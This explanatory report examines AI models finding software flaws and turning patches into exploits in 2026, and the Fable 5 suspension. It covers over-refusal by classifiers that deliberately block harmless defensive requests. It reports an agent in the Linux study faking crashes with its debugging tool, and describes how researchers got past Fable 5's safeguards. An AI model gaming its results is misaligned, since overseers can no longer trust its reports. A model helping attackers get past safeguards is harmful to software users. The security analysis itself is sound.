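More than 90% of the reviewed candidates were real in both columns. But "real" includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainers won't fix, for example because programs rarely reach the faulty code. Reviewers disagreed with the model more often about severity, confirming only 62% of the 1,752 candidates as high or critical. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues had reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, and said that at this rate there would be more than a thousand critical flaws. The larger sample suggests that the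 model overrates severity more than those first cases indicated. If 62% of all 6,202 candidates were high or critical, there would still be nearly 3,900 such flaws.

Outsiders could check only a small part of this. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, searched the published CVE entries and found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers. Only one of them explicitly mentioned Glasswing. VulnCheck separately found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its list of individual findings showed 202.

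Public records are scarce partly because Anthropic can withhold the details of a flaw for up to 135 days after reporting it. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that outsiders can later compare with the full report. A match shows that Anthropic has not changed the report since publishing the hash, but not that the flaw is serious.

### Were the showcased flaws exploitable?

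Some people took the February announcement for advertising. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had described only three of the hundreds of flaws it said it had found, and doubted that an attacker could exploit the one in OpenSC, a smart-card program. On 20 February, someone wrote on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) that the flaws still seemed to lack CVE numbers. The fix for Ghostscript was public by then but not yet in any release, so attackers could study it before most users could install it.

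Anthropic acknowledged that the April examples had limits too. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, but the flaw only let an attacker crash the machine. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic thought a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to exploit. The model also failed to build a working exploit for a third flaw, in software that keeps cloud customers separate.

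Other findings were much more dangerous. The model wrote an exploit that gave a stranger full control of a file server running the FreeBSD operating system. Another exploit could forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. It targeted wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Both flaws now have public CVE entries. The critics were right that a discovered flaw often can't be used in an attack, but when a search finds thousands of flaws, a few like these are enough to matter.

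### Can cheaper or open models do the same?

If anyone can find the same flaws with a cheap or freely downloadable model, restricting the best models achieves little. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 344 flaws in the Linux kernel and in the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run websites' code. The models had to build a proof of concept for each flaw. The researchers ran it on the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions of the software, and an AI judge decided whether it had triggered the right flaw. Of the solutions the judge accepted, 99.1% were correct.

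OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the 344 tasks, and GLM-5, an open model, solved 13, or about 4%. All these flaws were already public, so the models may have remembered some of them. Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview referring to published exploits while working on known Linux flaws. The benchmark work also uncovered two unreported flaws in Chrome's code, and Google paid $20,000 for one of them.

The security company Forescout measured how quickly weaker models were improving. In 2025 it tested 50 models, and 55% failed at basic flaw-finding and 93% failed at building exploits. In 2026 it gave eight newer models the same four small exercises. All eight found both flaws. Four built the easier exploit, and two of those, Opus 4.6 and the open model Kimi K2.5, also built the harder one. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found both flaws but refused to write either exploit.

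The gap was wider on real software. Forescout asked the eight models to find serious flaws in OpenNDS, which runs login pages for public Wi-Fi, and gave each model five tries. Opus 4.6 succeeded three times, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the open model DeepSeek v3.2 each succeeded once. GPT-5.3-Codex never succeeded. The other four were all open models, including Kimi K2.5, and they raised a false alarm on every try.

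DeepSeek may also have succeeded partly because its training data described the flaw. Four of the five successful runs reported the same flaw, which was already on the CVE list. All three models described it as the public entry does, although Forescout's researchers had concluded that a different type of memory was involved. The fifth run, by Opus 4.6, found a new flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed when they examined the program by hand.

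Forescout got further by combining Claude with ordinary code scanners. The combination produced 72 warnings about the latest OpenNDS version and dismissed 66. A second Claude agent then tested the remaining six on a running copy of the program and confirmed two. Without this kind of checking, the attacker, or the maintainers who receive the model's reports, would have to do most of the sorting.

In the spring of 2026, therefore, attackers limited to open models were at a considerable disadvantage in finding new flaws. This strengthens the case for refusals in one respect, because refusing to search for new flaws would have denied attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere. But it would also have denied that help to defenders such as Mozilla. Anthropic did not expect the disadvantage to last, because it thought many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

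### Who gains when flaws are found in bulk?

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but which now protect much open-source software. Developers can search new code for flaws before releasing it, so that attackers never get a chance to exploit them. They think attackers might gain more in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly.

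A simple calculation shows why the short term could be bad. Suppose that defenders find a share d of a program's flaws and fix a share p of those on every machine. If an attacker finds k flaws at random in the same program, the chance that at least one still works is

1 − (d × p)^k

Defenders have to fix nearly every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of reported flaws. If defenders find 90% of all flaws but fix only 12% of those, an attacker who finds one flaw has an 89% chance that it still works. If defenders fix 95% of the flaws they find, the chance falls to about 15%, but an attacker who finds ten flaws still has a 79% chance that at least one works.

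This is probably too pessimistic, because an attacker's discoveries are unlikely to be random. Two people who use similar models may well find the same flaws, in which case each fix removes a flaw the attacker would have found. Someone else independently found one of the 12 OpenSSL flaws within five weeks. According to VulnCheck, AISLE had found and fixed another OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. If such overlaps are common, the old estimates of how rarely people find the same flaw no longer apply, but two cases can't establish a rate. Overlap also makes slow repairs more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to find the flaws that are waiting for a fix.

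Repairs were slow mainly where volunteers had to make them. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies fixing their own code were faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Mozilla could also fix its 271 flaws and send the update to users itself. In the clinic booking example, better ways of finding flaws would not speed up any step between the volunteers writing a fix and the clinics receiving it.

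### The first criminal zero-day exploit believed to be built with AI

The first sign that criminals were using AI in this way came on 11 May, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Well-known criminal groups were jointly planning to attack many organisations through a popular open-source program for managing computers over the web. Their exploit, a short Python program, bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code sent to a phone) that follows a password. This was the first time Google had identified attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop.

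This was a logic error, unlike most of the flaws in Anthropic's counts. The developer had written an exception that wrongly trusted certain logins. Fuzzers rarely detect such mistakes because they don't crash the program, but a model that reads the code can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the check. The exploit also required a valid username and password, which the criminals would first have had to steal or buy.

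Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. Its evidence came from the exploit's code, which contained many textbook-style explanations, detailed help menus and an invented severity score, all typical of code written by language models. This is strong evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that one helped find the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the program.

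Google reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, who released a patch. Google said that this "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered with the exploit's use. The case shows that criminals could obtain a new exploit with AI's help, but not that they could cause serious damage with it.

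Google's analysts also saw attackers using AI to work on known flaws. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and test proofs of concept for them. Another group, UNC2814, told Gemini that it was a security expert examining routers, which a real researcher might also say. Google did not believe that the criminals behind the zero-day had used Gemini and did not name another model, so there is no public record of what they asked for or whether any model refused.

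## June 2026: patches turned into exploits within hours

An attacker who can't find a new flaw can wait until the maintainers fix one, then study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. People have done this for decades, but it took skill and often weeks. On 8 June 2026 Anthropic published tests in which Mythos Preview turned patches into exploits within hours. The results support the reuse view that published flaws are dangerous, but weaken its assumption that models can easily recognise and refuse the requests that matter.

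### Why a patch gives the flaw away

In the clinic booking example, the image component accepted files of any size, so the volunteers fixed it by adding a line that rejects files above a limit. Anyone who compares the old and new versions learns where the mistake was and that an oversized file triggers it.

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, automated part of this work. If P is the old version of a program and P′ the patched one, they wanted an input x for which

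P(x) is unsafe, but P′(x) is safe

Their software found the checks that the patch had added, calculated which inputs would fail them, and ran those inputs on the unpatched program. It produced such an input for each of five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes.

Brumley and colleagues called these inputs exploits, but their definition included inputs that only crash a program. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that a working exploit takes much more. An attacker has to find the relevant change, work out which input triggers the flaw, get that input to the faulty code, use the flaw to take control of the program, and adapt the exploit to each version of the target. The software automated only the search for a triggering input, usually the quickest step. Getting the input to the faulty code was the hardest, and gaining control could take several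 days.

Defenders compare patches too. The post's author once studied a Microsoft patch to write detection rules for the flaw that the Windows worm Blaster exploited, because the people who discovered the flaw would not release details.

### How long the work took people

Xiao and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's tests, say this work used to be slow enough to give defenders time to update. They cite WannaCry's 59 days and the roughly two weeks before a public exploit appeared for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which they say 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

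They seem to have taken that analysis to show the opposite of what it found. Of the 60 flaws in *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), attackers first exploited 25 (42%) after the patch. Attackers exploited 12% of the 60 within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month, so 16 of the 25 (27% of the 60) apparently took less than a month.

Other figures also suggest that exploits commonly took weeks to appear after a patch, but that this delay was far from guaranteed. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, examined 11,079 public exploits for catalogued flaws and found that half appeared within a month of the patch. Errata Security thought in 2008 that somebody probably had a working exploit for a major new flaw within 24 hours. So a few expert teams could already work very fast, but only on a few flaws at a time. AI could change how many people can do this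 work and how many patches they can cover.

### Firefox: 18 patches

Xiao and colleagues began with 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. They chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates by itself, and users only have to restart it. But Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix before users can install it. For these patches, the median wait for the release was 19 days.

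Each model worked in a closed environment without internet access. It received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and test versions of the software from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the maintainers' test from the code change because it might have shown how to trigger the flaw. They also withheld Mozilla's public advisory and the original bug report.

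A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version and not the new one. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 patches, with three tries at each. It produced the first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. Among Anthropic's public models, tested with their safeguards turned off, Opus 4.5 succeeded on two patches and Opus 4.8 on 11. In a separate test with 50 tries per patch, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the patches, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so on only one.

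The models then tried to turn these crashes into exploits. To pass, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that a website's code should never be able to reach, and again fail on the patched version. Mythos Preview built eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The gap between Mythos Preview and the public models was much wider for exploits than for crashes.

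The times are for the fastest successful attempt at each flaw, so the 12 hours is apparently how long the slowest of the eight exploits took, with all the attempts running in parallel.

### Windows: 21 patches without source code

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so an attacker has to compare compiled programs, which have lost most of the names and structure that make code readable. The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. Every model's training data ended before then, so none of the models could have memorised exploits for these flaws.

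The models received what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch: the compiled versions from before and after it, a partial reconstruction of the old version's code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public advisory. They had a low-privilege account on a running copy of the vulnerable system. The researchers reran each submission on a fresh machine and used another model to check for cheating.

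Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the 21 flaws, at a total cost of about $2,200. Opus 4.8 did so through 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 through 13 each. For eight of the flaws, Mythos Preview also built a complete exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700. None of the public models built a complete exploit, though Opus 4.8 built most of the necessary parts in several tries.

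News reports disagree about how long the eight exploits took. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* says all eight were ready within 18 hours, while Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) says the longest took 5.7 hours. Anthropic says the 18 crashes took up to six hours, so Axios may have used the figure for crashes. The calculations below use 18 hours.

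Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those 14, compared with five of the other seven. The ratings predict exploitation, so a crash alone doesn't prove them wrong. But one of the eight complete exploits was for a flaw in Microsoft's lowest category, "Exploitation Unlikely". Anyone who uses these ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be taking a larger risk than before.

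### What the tests left out

Anthropic was testing its own models, and it chose flaws whose exploitation it could check automatically. The Firefox test used only the engine that runs websites' code, not the full browser. In the full browser, an attacker would usually need at least one more flaw to get from that engine to the rest of the computer. All the Windows flaws were local, meaning the attacker must already be running a program on the machine. Neither set of exploits could spread by itself the way WannaCry did.

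The tests also left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Much of the work in GTG-1002's campaign was of this kind. The researchers had also picked out the security fixes in advance, whereas an attacker watching Firefox's public code would first have to recognise them among many ordinary changes.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon". This goes further than their results. The slowest exploits took longer than an afternoon, and Mythos Preview failed to exploit 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. It also worked in an environment that experts had built. Their results do support well the narrower claim that a model can do most of the skilled work on many patches at once.

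### The same work on Linux

Outside researchers had found something similar four months earlier with a different company's model. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the fixes for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. The flaws all came from a Google programme that pays for working exploits, so each was certainly exploitable. The agent could read the code, run programs on a vulnerable machine and inspect the machine's memory, but could not search the web.

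It triggered 56 of the flaws in a single run and 64 over repeated runs. Attempts, including failed ones, took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average, so each success in the first run cost about $7. The success rate was 59% for flaws fixed before the model's training data ended and 52% for later ones, a difference small enough to be chance. It was only 29% for flaws that depend on two operations happening at almost the same moment.

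Success again meant causing a crash, not building an exploit, so the study is comparable only with the first half of Anthropic's tests. The researchers checked the main experiment's successful runs by hand. They also rejected four cases across their two model settings in which the agent had used its debugging tool to fake a crash.

Maintainers usually attach a message to a fix explaining what it does. When Pu and colleagues removed these messages, the agent's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. In 13 cases the maintainers had not disclosed a triggerable flaw in the original message, and the agent still triggered six of them. Vaguer messages might therefore slow attackers down, but would not stop them. They would also make it harder for honest developers to recognise an urgent fix. This matters on Linux because companies that sell their own versions often take dozens of days to add a fix, and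 occasionally more than half a year.

### Cost per exploit and days of exposure

The Windows exploits cost

$15,700 ÷ 8 ≈ $1,960 each

while each crash cost $2,200 ÷ 18, or about $122. Ablon and Bogart's estimate of $30,000 for a zero-day exploit is not a fair comparison, because it included about a month spent finding the flaw, which a patch makes unnecessary. Building the exploit took their developers a median of 22 days. At the same salary, that would cost roughly $9,000 to $13,000, depending on whether these were calendar or working days. The model's price is somewhere around a fifth of that, though a buyer can't count on getting an exploit for any particular flaw.

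Even this reduction makes a large difference under Allodi and colleagues' break-even rule. In the earlier example, an attacker earned an average of 79 cents from each vulnerable machine, so to break even on a $30,000 exploit, they needed 38,000 machines that the old exploit could no longer reach. A $2,000 exploit would need only about 2,500. Owners would have fixed the first flaw on 2,500 machines after four days, compared with 16 weeks for 38,000. Attackers would therefore have much less reason to keep using an old exploit for years.

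The time saved matters as well. An owner is exposed to a finished exploit for

days of exposure = days until the fix is installed − days until the exploit exists

or zero if the fix comes first. The table compares an exploit that takes a person 30 days with one that takes a model 18 hours.

| When the owner has the fix | Exposure if the exploit takes 30 days | Exposure if it takes 18 hours |
|---|---|---|
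| Day 3: the shortest deadline for US federal agencies | None | About 2 days |
| Day 11: forced restart under Microsoft's automatic update service | None | About 10 days |
| Day 19: median wait for the Firefox releases in the study | None | About 18 days |
| Day 43: median full fix for a known exploited flaw | 13 days | About 42 days |

Organisations that were already slow to patch become about three times as exposed. Those that used to finish patching before the attacker had an exploit are now exposed too, and in the Firefox case users can't do anything because there is no release to install.

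The three-day deadline comes from an order CISA issued two days after Anthropic's study. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, the deadline applies when a flaw meets four conditions: the affected system is reachable from the internet, attackers can fully automate the attack, a successful attack gives them control, and there is evidence of real attacks. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws met all four, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could patch within three days.

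The order is a sensible use of limited staff, since teams often have to test a patch and shut systems down to install it. But the shortest deadline requires, among other things, evidence of real attacks, so it won't help the first victims. Xiao and colleagues add that factory controls and medical devices often have fixed maintenance schedules or depend on the manufacturer for updates. As a more lasting remedy for software in general, they suggest reducing the number of flaws, for example by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent memory errors.

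### A known flaw can still need a new exploit

On the discovery view, zero-days are worse partly because owners patch more machines against a known flaw each day. But for most of the first day, so few machines are patched that a published flaw is almost as useful to an attacker as a secret one. If owners fix 90% of machines within six months, as in the earlier example, 99% are still vulnerable after 18 hours, compared with 47% after the 59 days WannaCry took to arrive.

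Exploiting a patched flaw can also take much of the same work as exploiting a zero-day. The models in the Windows test had no old exploit to copy. The patch spared them the search for the flaw, but they still had to understand it, trigger it and get past the system's defences. "Known" can therefore mean that a working exploit is already in circulation, as with EternalBlue after the leak, or only that a fix is public. The reuse view's evidence about attackers' habits mostly concerns the first kind.

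Refusals work much better when the attacker names what they want. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can write an exploit from a flaw's catalogue entry, reports that leading models frequently refuse. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the information about the flaw was a code change, a component name and a severity rating, with no malware name, catalogue number or existing exploit. A request based on this information need not contain such a marker, as in the earlier example of a developer asking what a change prevents.

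Anthropic ran its tests with the safeguards off, so the results don't show how often a public model would refuse such a request. In the Linux study, Pu and colleagues examined 13 persistent failures by hand and traced them to the test set-up, unlucky timing or a wrong analysis of the flaw. None came from a refusal, although the researchers openly asked for a proof of concept.

The purpose of the work is also hard to recognise. A Windows researcher writing for Origin built one program that reports what Microsoft's monthly patches changed, and another that uses Claude to try to write exploits from those reports. The researcher notes that people compare patched and unpatched software for teaching, for finding related flaws and for attacking organisations that haven't updated.

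A safeguard could instead let a model explain a flaw and trigger a crash but not build the full exploit, as the strict policy in Linder and colleagues' framework does. In June 2026 this would have withheld the help that was hardest to get elsewhere, since Anthropic's public models could trigger most of the Windows flaws but could not fully exploit any. Many defenders need only a crash to check whether a machine is vulnerable. But Microsoft's rating of "Exploitation Unlikely" looked reasonable until a model built the exploit, and a defender whose model refuses that step would not be warned that such a rating is wrong.

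## June and July 2026: a model suspended over a request to fix code

On 9 June 2026, the day after publishing its tests on patches, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5, which lacked the usual cyber safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, and put Fable 5, the same model with strict safeguards, on general sale. Within three days, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws, the US government restricted both versions, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. According to Anthropic, the researchers had done little more than ask the model to read some code and fix the mistakes in it.

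### Safeguards at launch

Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers that look for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Anthropic passes any request the classifiers flag to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of help, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Another partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none, even when the partner tried 30 published jailbreak techniques.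 These requests were all plainly harmful, but the dispute that followed was about a dual-use request.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials on the evening of 11 June to share its researchers' report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon's spokesperson would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

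Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down and did not explain the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either version inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that night.

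According to an official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the immediate reason was another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

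David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the government's case in more detail. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that only the guardrails separated Fable's users from Mythos's hacking abilities, so a way around them had to be serious. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

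The worry was reasonable in principle. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview had turned eight Windows patches into complete exploits, while the public models had produced none. A jailbreak that gave everyone those abilities would have removed the reason for restricting Mythos. It is much less clear that Amazon's researchers had found such a jailbreak.

The government has given little evidence that they had. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, as the body that assesses such risks. Its account of the testimony includes no findings from such an assessment.

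### What the researchers got from the model

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and set up the Pentagon's first programme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with flaws already in the CVE list, and new code in which they had planted flaws. The report therefore didn't show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in software that people use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

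Anthropic then tried the same material on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

This is good evidence that the answers gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak. The flaws were easy, so weaker models would have matched Fable 5 on them regardless of what the method could do on harder code. A better test would use the same method on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't report such a test. If the method also worked on harder code, Sacks's worry was justified even though the demonstration was trivial.

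Moussouris denied that this was a jailbreak. Defenders need a model to fix mistakes, explain why each fix matters and check that it works, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Other security specialists took her side in an open letter to Lutnick, which more than 80 had signed by 14 June, according to Reuters. SC Media soon counted more than 100 signatories. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also complained that Fable 5 blocked basic defensive work.

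The signatories had a stronger case about the harm to defenders than about the model. The claim that it was "not uniquely good" is hard to reconcile with the 181 Firefox exploits that Mythos Preview built in a test where Opus 4.6 built two. Moussouris also acknowledged that colleagues who signed the letter had not read the Amazon report.

### The return

The government began easing the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies in that group. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

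In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, researchers at the body Kessler pointed to thought well of the safeguards whose supposed failure had led to the order. Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI tested the old ones.

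Anthropic had called the behaviour in the report routine defensive work, and the price of getting the model back was to block it.

### Four categories of request

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
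|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware, ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, tampering with power systems or medical devices | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised practice attacks), writing exploits, moving through a network after a break-in, security tests of industrial control systems, "high-uplift vulnerability finding" | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
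| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws, installing patches, analysing logs and malware, responding to break-ins | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

The first category covers most of the reuse view's concerns, and its requests often contain a marker. The second covers the discovery view's main concern. Several tasks that 2024 models often refused in the student defence competition, such as analysing malware and making a system's settings safer, now officially count as benign. The policy resembles the strict rule in Linder and colleagues' framework, because it generally allows a scan for common flaws but blocks the exploit.

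Anthropic blocks exploits because attackers can build them from published flaws and patches, as its own tests had just shown. Blocking them addresses the hardest step in that work and still lets anyone ask what a patch does. The boundary is unclear in places, because a proper test of a patch has to trigger the flaw in the old version and so can be close to a proof of concept.

Whether a penetration test is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. Anthropic acknowledges this, but blocks all penetration testing because it cannot yet tell which tests are legitimate. Earlier in 2026, AI companies had started programmes to check users' identities, which were meant to supply that information.

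### Harmless requests blocked on purpose

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. It calls the harmless or low-risk requests they block the "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Suppose a user finds a way of asking that makes the classifier rate requests as slightly safer than they are. Without a margin, the first requests to get through would be the mildest harmful ones, but with a wide margin they are requests that the developer blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this precautionary group.

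The cost is easy to underestimate because so few users are attackers. Suppose that people send a million requests, 100 of which are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

malicious requests blocked = 0.95 × 100 = 95

harmless requests blocked = 0.02 × 999,900 ≈ 20,000

Fewer than 1 in 200 blocked requests is malicious, and five malicious requests still get through. For half the blocked requests to be malicious, the classifier would have to wrongly block no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

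These figures are invented, but the real ones may not be much better. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in up to 5% of sessions, or up to 50,000 in a million. At the 5% rate, if 100 in a million sessions were malicious and the classifiers caught them all, 1 in 500 interventions would involve a malicious session. The 5% covers biology and copying as well as cybersecurity, and it predates the stricter classifier.

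As the margin widens, the classifier blocks more harmless requests for each additional malicious one it stops. If the classifier in the example caught 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocked 5% of harmless ones, it would stop four more malicious requests and about 30,000 more harmless ones, or 7,500 for each. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $5 of somebody's time, stopping each extra malicious request costs $37,500. That would be worthwhile if the request had more than a 1 in 160 chance of leading to an average data breach, which costs $6 million by IBM's figure. For a catastrophe costing $200 billion, a chance of about 1 in 5 million would be enough.

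The calculation assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. If another model would give the same help, the block prevents almost nothing, and honest users still pay the $37,500. The case for a wide margin therefore depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can get elsewhere.

Most users lose less than they would from a refusal, because Opus 4.8 answers instead. But the blocks fall mainly on programmers and security staff, some of whom will be blocked constantly, so even repeated blocks don't identify an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, Opus 4.8 answered. After the relaunch, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" and pointed out that flaws remain in the software whether or not a model is allowed to find them.

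### Judging uplift before anyone knows the flaw

Anthropic's rule is to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It doesn't want to block all searches for flaws, because defenders depend on them. It argues that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

This principle is sensible because it concentrates on help that an attacker can't get elsewhere. It also separates two kinds of request that earlier policies lumped together, but it is hard to apply. When a developer pastes a file and asks for mistakes, nobody knows yet what flaws it contains. It might have a missing size check, which almost any model would notice, or a flaw as hard to spot as the one Opus 4.6 found in the GIF library cgif. The classifier receives the same request and the same code in either case.

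A classifier can do better by examining the answer, since by then the model has found the flaw. The classifier would still have to estimate whether other models could have found it, and a flaw usually looks easier to find once somebody has explained it. The only direct check would be to give those other models the same code, without the answer, and see what they find.

Even that check needs a limit on the number of tries. If a rival model has a 2% chance of finding a flaw each time it looks, its chance of finding it at least once in n tries is

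1 − 0.98ⁿ

A model with a 2% chance of finding a flaw on one try has an 87% chance of finding it at least once in a hundred independent tries. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether such a flaw counts as "easily found". Forescout saw similar variation with the Wi-Fi program OpenNDS, where some models found a serious flaw on one try and missed it on the others.

Judging one flaw at a time can also miss the advantage of searching in bulk. Suppose Fable 5 would find each of 1,000 flaws in a single try, while the rival has a 2% chance per try. The rival could eventually find any one of them, so perhaps none counts as high-uplift. But finding all 1,000 would take it about 50,000 tries, with many false alarms to sort through, so an attacker who got those flaws from Fable 5 would have gained a great deal.

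Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 avoids part of the problem, because the user gets only what a widely available model can find, whatever the code contains. Nobody has to predict the flaw or how hard it is to find, as long as the classifier treats every serious search as though the flaw might be hard to find. This is probably the most reliable available way to enforce the rule. It is also blunt, because a maintainer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 loses the findings she couldn't have got elsewhere.

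### A scale for jailbreaks

Some way around a model's safeguards will probably always exist. Resilient Cyber reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard such prompts are to find or how much harm they allow. Anthropic had argued in June that no company could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall it. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners therefore drafted a scale for deciding which jailbreaks matter.

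The scale has four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak unlocks help that greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
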